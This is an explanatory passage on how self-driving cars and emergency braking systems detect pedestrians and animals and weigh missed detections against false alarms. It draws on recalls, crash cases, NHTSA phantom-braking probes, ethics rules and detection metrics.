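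Adding more ordinary examples may not solve this. Suppose that among 100 recorded wheelchair users, 95 sit upright and roll forwards, and one moves backwards by pushing with their feet. Ten times as much data of the same kind would contain 950 of the first and 10 of the second. The network would become more confident about the usual pattern but still have few examples of the other. Its predictions for someone moving backwards could even get worse, because software that has learned that wheelchair users travel the way they face will forecast the wrong direction.

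Developers can search for unusual cases or stage them. They can also train the network to detect the person and the mobility aid separately, so that it may still detect a person in an unfamiliar wheelchair. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* describes a dataset of 5,819 images made for this approach, which matches each aid to the nearest person.

### Do these results apply to cars on the road?

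All these studies used research models, and critics of the first one objected to this. Georgia Tech, where Wilson and colleagues worked, explained that the team could not examine the industry's models or training data because neither was public. Jie Zhang, who co-wrote the study by Li and colleagues, likewise says in The Engineer's *Age and race biases found in autonomous vehicle pedestrian detection systems* that car manufacturers don't release the details of their pedestrian-detection software. Neither study could therefore compare its results with a manufacturer's own miss rates for each group.

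The objection is right about the size of the gaps. A miss rate of 44% for children in single images does not mean that a car on the road misses 44% of children, because carmakers can train on far more data and their cars get many images of each child as they approach. The objection is also fairly strong for skin tone in cars with lidar, which supplies its own infrared light. Skin tones differ much less at those wavelengths than in visible light.

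Detection is weaker for children, because every sensor receives less information from a smaller body. With lidar pulses 0.2 degrees apart, an adult at 40 metres returns about 44 points, while a child 1.1 metres tall and 30 centimetres wide returns about 17. ADAC's trials with a child dummy in dark clothing confirmed that production cars can detect children, but the trials don't show whether the cars detect children as early as they detect adults.

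A manufacturer could use its own recordings to find out whether its system misses some groups more often. It would have to run the software exactly as installed in the car and have people label everyone in the recordings without relying on the system's detections, which leave out the people it missed. It would also need many encounters with different people. If the system completely misses 1 adult in 1,000 and 2 children in 1,000, a study needs about 23,500 encounters with each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference.

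Measuring how far away the car first detects each person would take far fewer encounters. If that distance typically varies by 10 metres between encounters (the standard deviation), about 175 people in each group would be enough to find an average difference of 3 metres. Outside testers could measure this distance on a track with dummies that differ only in height or skin colour, but they would need the manufacturer's detection logs.

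Tests should also measure braking, because a car can detect two people equally well and still brake differently for them. Human drivers show racial and gender biases in whom they stop for at crossings, and *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) warns that language models used to make driving decisions can acquire the same biases.

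## Does the car need to know that an obstacle is a person?

If cars stopped for anything solid in their path, including a wheelchair or the dummy in reflective workwear that most of ADAC's cars failed to handle, it would matter less that detectors miss children and wheelchair users. Many engineers therefore give a car a second way of detecting obstacles, which doesn't depend on labels. The US standard's definition of AEB is broad enough to include this, since it covers systems that detect imminent collisions with "vehicles, objects, and road users".

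This approach works well for something already in front of the car, but less well for something at the roadside that might move. It also doesn't help the car determine what a person wants it to do.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

The simplest lidar check for obstacles uses the road surface. Suppose a lidar sits 1.9 metres above a flat road and sends a pulse 2 degrees downward. On an empty road, the pulse hits the ground 54 metres ahead. If the echo comes back from 40 metres, something is standing there, and it must be at least half a metre tall, because that is the height of the pulse at that distance. This calculation needs no training images, so it works equally well for a person in a strange costume.

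Many systems collect such readings in an occupancy grid. This is a map that divides the space around the car into cells, perhaps 20 centimetres across, and stores the probability that each cell contains something. After every scan, the software updates the odds for each cell:

new odds = old odds × P(reading if occupied) / P(reading if empty)

Suppose an echo is five times as likely from an occupied cell as from an empty one, and the odds that a cell is occupied start at 1 to 100. Four scans with an echo raise the odds to 625 to 100, a probability of 86%. At ten scans a second this takes 0.4 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 5 to 6 metres in that time. A pulse that passes through a cell lowers the odds. Cells that no pulse reaches, such as those behind a parked van, remain unknown, and a well-designed planner does not treat them as empty.

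A basic grid shows where things are but not how they are moving. More advanced grids estimate a speed and direction for each cell, so the software can follow a moving cluster without classifying it. This might have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software stopped using the woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

Engineers can also train a detector to find objects of unknown type and label them all "object". Ordinary training works against this because it treats anything nobody marked, such as a sofa in the road, as background. One remedy is to ignore unmarked clusters of lidar points that stand clear of the ground, so that training doesn't penalise the network for drawing a box around the sofa. Another is to automatically mark clusters whose points move together from one scan to the next.

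Radar can provide a simpler check, the time to collision, which is an object's distance divided by its closing speed. For anything 30 metres away and approaching at 15 metres a second, that is two seconds.

In San Francisco, Cruise's car began to brake because the space ahead was occupied, even though its software could not track the woman accurately. By then, the car was only a quarter of a second from hitting her.

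### What these checks miss

Someone lying on the road is difficult for a lidar check as well as for a camera detector. If the rows of lidar pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, a person whose body rises 25 centimetres above the road intercepts about two rows at 40 metres and at most one at 80 metres. The software also needs an accurate estimate of where the road surface is. If it gets the slope wrong by one centimetre per metre, it misplaces the surface by 40 centimetres at 40 metres. Placing the surface too high would hide the person, and placing it too low would make bare road look like an obstacle.

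A car doesn't need to avoid everything that returns an echo. Exhaust vapour, spray and drifting plastic bags can all fill cells in the grid, so a car that brakes for every occupied cell will often brake unnecessarily.

Avoiding solid objects also doesn't keep a car out of places it shouldn't enter, such as areas where people are working on foot. The gap between two traffic cones is empty space, but the cones mark a closed lane. The Washington Times (2026) reports that seven Waymo cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

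After that recall, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in them.

### Cars that go straight from sensors to steering

End-to-end systems may not label obstacles at all. Engineers train a network on recordings of human driving until the path it produces from the sensor data is close to the one the human took. If drivers in the recordings slow down for pedestrians, the network can learn to do so without producing the label "pedestrian".

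An end-to-end system may still represent people internally. Engineers can check by training a small extra network to predict from the main network's internal signals whether a person is present. Many designs also produce boxes or occupancy maps alongside the driving path, partly because learning to produce them can improve the driving. Some end-to-end systems therefore do use labels.

A planner that doesn't use labels can't be misled by a wrong one. It can also learn from cues that no annotator would have marked, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. But training it to imitate human drivers does little to teach it rare cases, because they barely affect its average error. Suppose its path differs from the human's by 1 metre on average, but by 10 metres in one clip out of 10,000, in which a man is lying in the road. That clip raises the average error by only about a millimetre. Engineers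 have to find such clips and give them extra weight in training.

A network can also learn the wrong cue. If the car ahead was usually braking too when drivers in the recordings braked for pedestrians, the network may rely on that car's brake lights and fail to brake for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead.

Without labels, nobody can calculate an ordinary miss rate, so testers have to judge the system by what the car does. They can replay a scene with the pedestrian digitally removed and compare the car's path in the two versions. If the car slows equally in both, it wasn't slowing for the pedestrian. Testers also need to know which situations they have covered. Gu and colleagues built a method that sorts recordings by crossing situation, including groups of pedestrians that merge or split as they cross, and tried it on a public dataset with more than 150 annotated crossing videos. Sorting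 scenes this way shows which situations the tests have left out, but not whether a car handles a given situation well.

Crash investigations also become harder without object labels. In Tempe, the NTSB could list each label that Uber's software had given the woman and explain how the changes affected her predicted path. A purely end-to-end system would leave investigators with only sensor data, the car's planned path and many internal numbers.

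### What the label is for

A label is mainly useful for predicting what an object might do next. A person standing at the kerb and a lamp post beside her are both stationary, but she could set off in any direction and, at 2 metres a second, be 4 metres away in two seconds. A car that treated them alike would either have to drive very slowly down an ordinary street in case a lamp post moved, or pass the person much too fast because it assumed she would stay still.

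Measured movement can replace the label once she starts walking, but by then the car has lost some of its distance for braking.

Labels also determine how much room the car should leave. German traffic rules require drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking pedestrians and cyclists in towns, and 2 metres elsewhere. A car can pass much closer to a bollard. If the car fails to recognise someone as a person, it can pass close enough to frighten or endanger them, even if it never touches them.

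Hard braking puts the people in and behind the car at some risk, which is worth taking to avoid hitting a person but not a cardboard box. After a collision, the car needs to determine whether it may have hit someone. If it has knocked over a bin, it can usually pull out of traffic, but if it has hit a person, it should stay where it is and call for help, because the person may be underneath.

Software can't always identify whether an obstacle is a person, but it can assume that it is. Cruise's software did this after a collision for every object other than a vehicle. Before a collision, the same default would cause more needless braking, so engineers are more likely to reserve it for objects roughly the size of a person that are in or near the car's path.

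### When a person gives instructions

A police officer directing traffic is an obstacle to avoid, but she is also telling drivers what to do. A car has to detect her, recognise that she has authority, read her gesture and work out whether she means it for this car. It must then remember the instruction until she or someone else cancels it.

In November 2026 Waymo filed a recall over a fault that Rivers describes as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo finished updating their software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

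Together, the two accounts suggest that the car recognised the officer and interpreted her signal correctly, but acted as though the instruction had lapsed once it could no longer detect her. Better detection would not necessarily have fixed that. It makes sense for a tracker to drop a pedestrian who has been out of sight for a while, since she may have walked away, but the car should keep obeying an instruction to stop when a passing lorry blocks its view of the person who gave it.

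A car that remembers an instruction still has to decide whether to obey it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. If it obeys everyone, any passer-by could send it into cross traffic, but if it obeys only people in uniform, it would ignore a bystander who is trying to keep cars away from a crash. Human drivers decide partly from context, such as broken traffic lights or an ambulance nearby, which the label "person" doesn't include.

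### Dogs, cats, deer and kangaroos

Animals are a good test of the boundary between people and other obstacles. They are solid and move by themselves, and hitting a large one can kill the people in a car, but they rank below humans in most ethical and legal rules.

Driver assistance often treats people differently from other obstacles. Volvo Cars' *Opportunity to reduce speed with assistance during collision risks* lists the most that the braking function can reduce a car's speed for each of four kinds of obstacle. The last column applies these figures to a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 70 km/h.

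| Obstacle | Largest cut in speed | Lowest impact speed from 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 60 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Cyclist | 50 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Pedestrian | 45 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Large animal | 15 km/h | 55 km/h |

At 55 km/h the car would still have 62% of its original kinetic energy, compared with 13% at 25 km/h. The figures don't show why the car brakes so much less for animals. Volvo may have chosen this, or the software may recognise animals later.

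In 2017 Volvo's system was designed to detect deer, elk, caribou and moose, but it misjudged the distance to kangaroos. Jalopnik's *Volvo's Driverless Cars Can't Figure Out Kangaroos* quotes a Volvo engineer who said that a kangaroo looked farther away in mid-air and closer when it landed. A system that judges distance by where an object meets the ground would make this error. With a camera 1.4 metres above the road, it would place a kangaroo 30 metres away, with its feet half a metre off the ground, at about 47 metres. Lidar measures distance directly, so it would avoid the error without having to identify the animal. Identifying it as a kangaroo does help the car predict its next hop.

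Driverless cars do respond to smaller animals. Waymo reported to NHTSA (2026) that a dog came out between two parked cars in San Francisco in June 2026. The Waymo car slowed and steered left, but the dog ran into its front right side and was injured. Waymo didn't say in the report whether the software labelled the dog as an animal or just as an obstacle, and the car might have responded the same way in either case.

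In records of such crashes, a dog counts as property. The form for the June crash lists property damage and no reported injury. After a Waymo car with a safety driver killed a dog in May 2023, the California report also listed the dog under property damage, according to Fortune (2023). In *Waymo hits a dog*, the No Kill Advocacy Center counted at least 14 Waymo collisions with animals between mid-2021 and late 2025, five of them fatal. This count can't show whether Waymo's cars avoid animals better or worse than human drivers do, because it doesn't include the distance driven or a comparable count for human drivers.

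### The cat under the car

The best-known of these deaths is that of KitKat, a shop cat in San Francisco's Mission District. A driverless Waymo ran over him on 27 October 2025, and Waymo confirmed it three days later. The company first said the cat had "darted" under the car as it pulled away, but security video later contradicted this. Mission Local (2025) reports that KitKat had been under the car for about 25 seconds while it waited for passengers. A woman crouched by the front wheel to coax him out, and the car drove off once she had moved back.

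Waymo's cars have no sensors underneath, so once KitKat was under the car, no detector could have found him, with or without a label. Trackers do keep a record of objects they briefly lose, so Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, was too sweeping when she told Mission Local that autonomous vehicles forget whatever goes under them because they have no memory. But the highway tracker described earlier drops an object after half a second, and KitKat was out of sight for about 50 times as long.

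The software could have kept the space under the car marked as occupied until something came out, without recognising a cat. But cars that did this for every leaf and paper bag would spend a lot of time stopped. Labelling the object would help the software decide when to wait. A sensor under the car would be a more direct solution, and might also have detected the woman whom Cruise's car dragged.

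The crouching woman was another clue. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in automotive technology, told The New York Times in *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) that the car probably couldn't tell that someone looking underneath it might signal a problem. He said Waymo's cars could, however, interpret police hand signals. The recall a year later showed that even those could cause trouble. The car seems to have handled the woman correctly as an obstacle, because it waited until she was out of its path. A human driver couldn't have seen under the car either, but might well have asked her what was wrong.

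### Human life before animals and property

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the transport ministry, published 20 rules in 2017. Under these rules, when a crash is unavoidable, the software must put human life first and accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. It must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also rejected offsetting one victim against another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. A 2021 German law requires driverless vehicles to give human life the highest priority and forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics.

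In 2020 an independent expert group reported to the European Commission on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. The group paid more attention to how ordinary driving divides risk among road users than to choices at the moment of a crash. It argued that cars might have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users.

Both approaches need the label "person". They also allow more specific labels, as long as the car uses them to take care and not to choose whom to hit. The German rules allow a car to slow down more for a child than for an adult, and German traffic law already requires drivers to take extra care around children and older people. The commission prohibited steering towards an old man to spare a young one.

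A rule that puts humans first is hard to apply when every outcome is uncertain. Suppose a car that brakes in its lane has a 90% chance of hitting a dog, while swerving would spare the dog but carry a 1% chance of hitting a cyclist. If the planner compares expected harm, it stays in its lane whenever it counts harm to the cyclist as more than 90 times as bad as harm to the dog. If people had absolute priority, even a one-in-a-million risk to the cyclist would rule out the swerve. Absolute priority might also forbid braking for the dog, because braking slightly endangers anyone following. Engineers therefore have to choose either a ratio between the harms or a level of risk to ignore, and the rules specify neither.

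It is hard to tell how far companies follow these rules, because they rarely publish the weights that their planners use. Volvo's braking limits are consistent with putting pedestrians before animals, but they may reflect technical ability more than ethics. Waymo's dog crash in June 2026 shows that its software will brake and steer for an animal, but not how it weighs animals against people, since the report mentions no one put at risk by the manoeuvre. KitKat's case involved no such conflict, because the car could have waited without endangering anyone. An end-to-end system may have no explicit weights to inspect, so testers would have to infer its priorities from many staged scenes.

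A planner that never considers age complies with the ban on ranking people, but the car still exposes children to more risk if its detector misses them more often than it misses adults, as the research detectors did. Nobody has to program this difference in risk, so an inspection of the planner wouldn't find it. The European group's focus on how risk is distributed addresses this problem better than a rule about whom to hit.

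## How is a missed person weighed against a false alarm?

A self-driving car's software can rarely identify a person in the car's path with certainty, so it has to brake based on the probability that someone is there. Braking unnecessarily does some harm, but far less than failing to brake for a person. The probability needed to trigger braking depends on the ratio between these two harms.

### When braking is worth it

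Suppose the probability that a person is in the car's path is *p*. Call the harm from hitting that person C_miss, and the harm from braking hard for nothing C_false. If the car carries on, the average harm is *p* × C_miss. If it brakes, and braking always prevents the collision, the average harm is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Braking is the better choice when

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

which rearranges to

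*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake whenever the probability that someone is there exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and if it is 10 times as bad, about 9%.

Nobody can measure exactly how many times worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to stop needlessly. But if, for example, one needless stop in 1,000 caused an injury as bad as hitting a pedestrian, and the other 999 did no harm, the ratio would be 1,000 to 1.

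### What the rule leaves out

The rule needs a true probability, but the miscalibrated scores that Beemelmanns and colleagues measured are far too inaccurate for a threshold of 0.1%. Engineers can instead run the software on recorded driving, count both kinds of error at each score threshold, and choose the threshold with the least total harm. How well that threshold works depends on how closely the recordings match the roads where the car will drive.

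The rule also allows only two actions, although a car can slow down slightly while it collects more evidence. The figures below are invented and expressed in units of one needless hard stop.

| Action | Harm if nobody is there | Harm if a person is there |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 |
| Slow gently | 0.05 | 400 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 0 |

With these figures, carrying on is best when *p* is below about 0.008%, slowing gently is best from there to about 0.24%, and braking hard is best above that. Adding the option to slow gently more than doubles the probability needed for a hard stop, and the car starts responding to a possible person at a much lower probability.

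The harm from a needless stop also varies with speed and with the traffic behind. If the driver behind copies the car's slowing after a reaction time *t*, the gap between the two vehicles shrinks by *t* times the speed lost. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a needless cut of 5 mph (2.2 m/s) shrinks the gap by about 3 metres. A needless stop from 65 mph (29 m/s) would shrink it by 44 metres, but a driver following one second behind has only 29. On an empty residential street at 20 mph, a needless stop does little more than jolt the passengers. A single threshold for braking would be too low on some roads and too high on others, and there is good reason for software that can detect a lorry close behind to require stronger evidence before it stops dead on a freeway.

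### Why rare emergencies make false alarms common

A system that decides ten times a second whether to brake makes 36 million decisions in 1,000 hours of driving, which might take two or three years. If it wrongly decides to brake once in every million decisions, it brakes unnecessarily 36 times. The car may meet one real emergency in that time. Even if the system brakes correctly for it, only one of the 37 brakings is needed.

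If missing a person is counted as 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, 36 needless stops for one rescue are still worthwhile, because the stops do 36 units of harm and the rescue prevents 1,000. The driver may disagree after being frightened 36 times, particularly if she would have braked in time herself.

Rarity also affects *p*, so the car needs strong evidence to reach even a threshold of 0.001 and wouldn't brake for every shadow. If the one emergency lasts two seconds, a person is in danger during 20 of the 36 million decisions, so the odds before any sensor data are about 1 to 1.8 million. To raise them to 1 to 1,000, the evidence must be 1,800 times as likely with a person in the path as without. The camera and lidar scores in the earlier fusion example multiplied the odds by only 12.

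### The price of waiting for another frame

Many trackers reduce false alarms by waiting for several matching frames. If a detector raises a false alarm in one frame out of 1,000, and errors are independent between frames, the chance of false alarms in three given consecutive frames is one in a billion.

At 44 mph, roughly the speed of Uber's car in Tempe, a car travels about 2 metres in a tenth of a second. At ten frames a second, it travels about 4 metres while waiting for two more frames. If it had just enough room to stop at 7 m/s² before the wait, it now hits the person at about 17 mph. During Uber's one-second action suppression, a car at that speed would travel nearly 20 metres.

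The chance of three false frames in a row is also much higher than one in a billion, because errors in successive frames usually have the same cause. A reflection or shadow that causes a false detection in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. If a false frame is followed by another 90% of the time, the chance of three in a row is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about one in 1,200. Waiting for three frames would then remove only 19% of the false alarms.

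Errors can last much longer than three frames. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, describe a tracker that reported a nonexistent car about 25 metres ahead for 39 frames, or 19 seconds. A different system failed to report a real car almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds. A car could not safely wait long enough to expose the first error, and waiting does not help with the second. Evidence from another kind of sensor helps more, as long as the same thing doesn't cause both sensors to make the error.

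### Measuring errors by the braking they cause

Kaul and colleagues, at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the University of Freiburg, score each false alarm by the slowing it would cause, and each miss by the hardest braking the car would need. A plain count of errors would give a false alarm lasting a tenth of a second the same weight as one lasting 19 seconds.

For a false alarm, they first calculate the steady deceleration that would keep the car from reaching the phantom:

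*a* = (*v* − *u*)² / (2 × (*R* − (*v* − *u*) × *t*))

Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* is the phantom's apparent speed, *R* is its distance, and *t* is the delay before the brakes act. If a car is moving at 8 m/s (29 km/h) towards a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead, and the delay is 0.3 seconds, it covers 2.4 metres before it starts to brake. Stopping in the remaining 22.6 metres requires a deceleration of 8²/(2 × 22.6), or about 1.4 m/s². Passengers would notice this but probably not mind it much.

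The researchers then multiply the average deceleration by the time the phantom lasts and call the result False Speed Reduction. If the phantom in the example lasted one second, its score would be 1.4 m/s, or about 5 km/h. The 19-second phantom scored 7.2 m/s (26 km/h), but a check for sudden hard braking would have missed it because it never required a deceleration of more than 1.6 m/s².

The score's name is somewhat misleading because the calculation uses recordings in which the car never slowed for the phantom, so the braking demand can keep adding up after a braking car would have stopped. The highest score in the study was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, which is more speed than any car on those streets could have lost. The score is more useful for ranking false alarms than for predicting how much a car would slow.

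The score for a miss, Maximum Deceleration Rate, is the hardest braking needed at any moment while the miss lasts. Suppose a woman is standing in the lane and a car approaches at 50 km/h with the same 0.3-second delay. The car would need to brake at 2.7 m/s² from 40 metres away, 6.1 m/s² from 20 metres and 9.8 m/s² from 14 metres, which is about the limit for tyres on a dry road. If the detector misses her from 40 metres down to 20, the miss scores 6.1. The full calculation also allows for missed objects that are moving, speeding up or slowing down.

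Kaul and colleagues tried both scores on three systems, using two public collections of driving recordings. The table gives their results for cars in nuScenes. Each phantom or missed car counts once, however long the error lasted.

| System | Sensors | Phantom cars | Total False Speed Reduction | Missed cars | Total Maximum Deceleration Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | Lidar | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s | 3,252 | 7,550 m/s² |
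| CenterPoint | Lidar | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s | 3,554 | 8,247 m/s² |
| BEVFusion | Lidar and camera | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s | 3,865 | 9,766 m/s² |

CenterPoint reported more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but its phantoms would have caused a third less slowing in total. BEVFusion reported about a tenth as many phantoms as either, but it missed 19% more cars than AB3DMOT. These results don't show which detector is best, because the researchers kept every detection that scored above 0.1. The systems' scores are calibrated differently, so that threshold may have been stricter for BEVFusion than for the others.

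Across the tests, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the researchers' danger limits. They class a miss as critical if it would require braking at 4 m/s² or more, and a false alarm as critical if its score reaches 2.5 m/s. Most errors in these recordings therefore mattered little. The true share of dangerous errors may be even smaller, because the filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes and road layout. About 90% of the critical missed cars in nuScenes were outside the recording car's path, and most were more than 20 metres to the side.

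The percentages don't apply to people, because the study covered only cars and trucks. A child on the pavement is more likely to move into the lane than a car parked 2 metres from it. A collision that would only dent a car can kill a pedestrian, so a limit on misses that is acceptable for vehicles may be too lax for people.

The two scores are in different units, metres per second and metres per second squared, so someone still has to decide how much needless slowing is worth accepting to avoid a miss.

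### Phantom braking on the road

Drivers call it phantom braking when a vehicle brakes for a hazard that doesn't exist. NHTSA has investigated it in several makes of car and in heavy trucks. For each case, the table gives the number of allegations NHTSA had at the last step listed. These allegations may relate to the fault, and NHTSA had not confirmed them all.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Reports of crashes | Reports of injury | Last step |
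|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | about 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed without action, June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–22, and Accord, 2018–22 | nearly 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 | Upgraded, April 2024 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–22, and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 | Upgraded, January 2025 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2018–19 | 156,376 | 264 | 2 | 8 | Upgraded for 2019 models, December 2024 |
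| Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks, 2017–22 | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 | Upgraded, October 2025 |

"Upgraded" means NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, which according to Newsday is the last step before the agency can seek a recall. The Atlas reports come from *Volkswagen Preliminary Evaluation PE23017* (2024). For the Insight and Passport, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists three injury incidents in its table and two in its text.

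The problem dates back to at least 2019, when Claims Journal reported an investigation of the Nissan Rogue after more than 840 complaints, 14 reported crashes and five injuries.

Tesla's case had by far the most reports and no known crashes. It covered cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but not AEB. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speeds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, a loss of 20 mph shortens the gap by about 13 metres. That is unpleasant, but enough to cause a crash only if the driver is following very closely, which fits NHTSA's finding of a low demonstrated hazard.

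Some of the reports coincided with Tesla's move away from radar in mid-2021, which suggests that radar had been helping to rule out phantom obstacles, although the software changed too. Tesla released updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but complaints had also risen with recalls and news coverage, so part of the fall may be due to fading publicity. NHTSA closed the case but says this is not a finding that the cars have no defect.

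The larger Honda case does concern AEB. Carrier Management (2024) gives the number of reports as 2,876, and NHTSA counted 93 injury incidents and 47 crashes after removing duplicates. Honda suggested that some customers didn't understand the system's limits. Many owners complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Both responses are understandable when a fault depends on a particular shadow or bend in the road, but the owners' cars could still brake unexpectedly.

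A false alarm rate can't be calculated from these numbers, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. But they suggest that the Hondas braked falsely much less often than once per million decisions. At that rate, or 36 false brakings per 1,000 hours, 3 million cars averaging an hour's driving a day would brake falsely about 39 million times a year. Even if owners reported only one event in 1,000, the Hondas' actual total would be less than a tenth of that.

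In July 2026 Honda offered a free software update for the 2018–20 Accord and most 2017–19 CR-Vs. American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) first attributed "unexpected vehicle deceleration" to "software programming issues". A week later the company reissued the bulletin without that explanation and described the update as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing when, or how strongly, the car slows. American Honda (2026) told dealers it expected to start notifying owners in late August. The company did not explain in either version whether the change makes the car less likely to brake for a real hazard, which owners would need to know to judge the update.

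The trucks had fewer reports than the CR-V and Accord, but a larger share involved crashes, about 7% compared with 1.6%. Part of the reason may be that fleets don't report harmless jolts. In NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), Daimler Truck North America says that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by about 5 mph. Even if that is true, the remaining activations could be dangerous enough to account for the 24 crash reports, one of which involved a death.

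NHTSA also compared the AEB systems on these trucks. Three versions of Daimler's own Detroit Assurance had similar failure rates, while another system, OnGuard, had far fewer claims on the same models, so phantom braking at Detroit Assurance's rate was avoidable. But OnGuard may have had a better detector, or it may simply have braked less readily. We could tell which only by counting the real hazards each system missed.

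### Drivers who switch the system off

Owners of the 2017–19 CR-V and 2018–20 Accord also sued Honda over the braking. Some said they had stopped driving their cars because of it, according to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*, although a driver can turn the system off with a button. Honda argued that no such system can be perfect and that an imperfect system isn't necessarily defective.

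Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) reports that the jury rejected the contract claims but deadlocked on a claim under California consumer law, so the headline overstates Honda's success. Honda's argument is sound to a point, because any detector with a useful threshold will sometimes be wrong. But it doesn't show that Honda had chosen a good threshold, or that a better detector wouldn't have reduced both kinds of error.

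Drivers can switch AEB off, which in practice limits how many false alarms a manufacturer can accept. Suppose AEB prevents 50% of the collisions that drivers would otherwise have with pedestrians, and a lower threshold would raise this to 60%. If the extra false alarms make one driver in five switch the system off, it prevents 60% of collisions in only 80% of cars, or 48% overall. The lower threshold prevents fewer collisions than the original one if more than one driver in six switches the system off.

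### Driver assistance, driverless cars and who decides

If human drivers avoid 99 of every 100 people whom AEB misses, the average harm from a miss is a hundredth of what it would be without a driver. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 between the harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm becomes 10 to 1, and the threshold for braking rises from 0.1% to about 9%. This is a good reason for AEB to hold back while the driver still has time to act, but a weaker one in the last second before impact, when a driver who hasn't touched the brake has probably not seen the person. An AEB system that monitors the pedals and steering wheel can reasonably be designed to require strong evidence early on and weaker evidence later.

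A driverless car has no such backup, so its threshold should stay low throughout. A low threshold also causes fewer problems than it would in AEB, because the car can ease off early instead of braking hard, and passengers can't turn off the detector if it annoys them. False alarms still hurt the operator by causing delays, blocked traffic and rear-end collisions.

Uber's test car fell between the two, since its action suppression made sense only with an attentive operator.

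A manufacturer may also weigh the two errors differently from the public because they have different consequences for it. Drivers notice phantom braking and complain to the manufacturer and NHTSA, but when AEB misses a pedestrian, the driver usually gets the blame. For example, NHTSA is investigating Daimler Truck's Freightliner Cascadia for braking at nothing, while in May 2026 a Washington State jury found the company not at fault for selling one without pedestrian AEB. Shook (2026), the law firm that defended the company, reports that the jury assigned 85% of the fault to the driver and his employer and 15% to the person killed. The firm calls the verdict an important precedent, but a jury verdict doesn't bind other courts. The case was also about the absence of the feature, so it is weak evidence of who would be liable if a truck had pedestrian AEB and its threshold was too high.

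Regulators can correct this imbalance by requiring a minimum level of performance. In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard that requires AEB, including pedestrian AEB, on new light vehicles. Carmakers objected that it would cause more false alarms (Boigon, 2024, *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*). In 2025 NHTSA granted parts of their petitions to reconsider the rule (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*).

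The carmakers have an interest in a looser standard, but their objection is partly right. A car that must stop from a higher speed has to start braking farther away, when it has less evidence. With the same sensors and software, it will either miss more people or brake for more false alarms. Better sensors or detection software can reduce both errors, and a standard gives manufacturers a reason to pay for them.

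The balance between misses and false alarms should not be left to manufacturers or drivers alone, because the person most at risk from a miss is outside the car and has no say in what they choose. A regulator can limit both kinds of error and let engineers decide how to meet the limits. Both limits are needed because a car could meet a limit on misses by braking at shadows until its owner turns the system off, or meet a limit on false alarms by hardly ever braking.

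## What do detection scores measure, and what do they leave out?

A regulator has to count misses and false alarms before it can limit them. The standard scores compare a detector's boxes with the annotators' boxes. They give everyone included in the test the same weight, whether they are far down the pavement or directly in front of the car.

### From boxes to scores

Most pedestrian benchmarks count a detection as correct if its overlap with the person's true box, measured as intersection over union (IoU), is more than 0.5. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the detection counts as correct. If the box is 14 pixels off, the IoU falls to 0.48 and the benchmark records two errors, a miss for the person and a false alarm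 for the box, although a car might well brake with either box.

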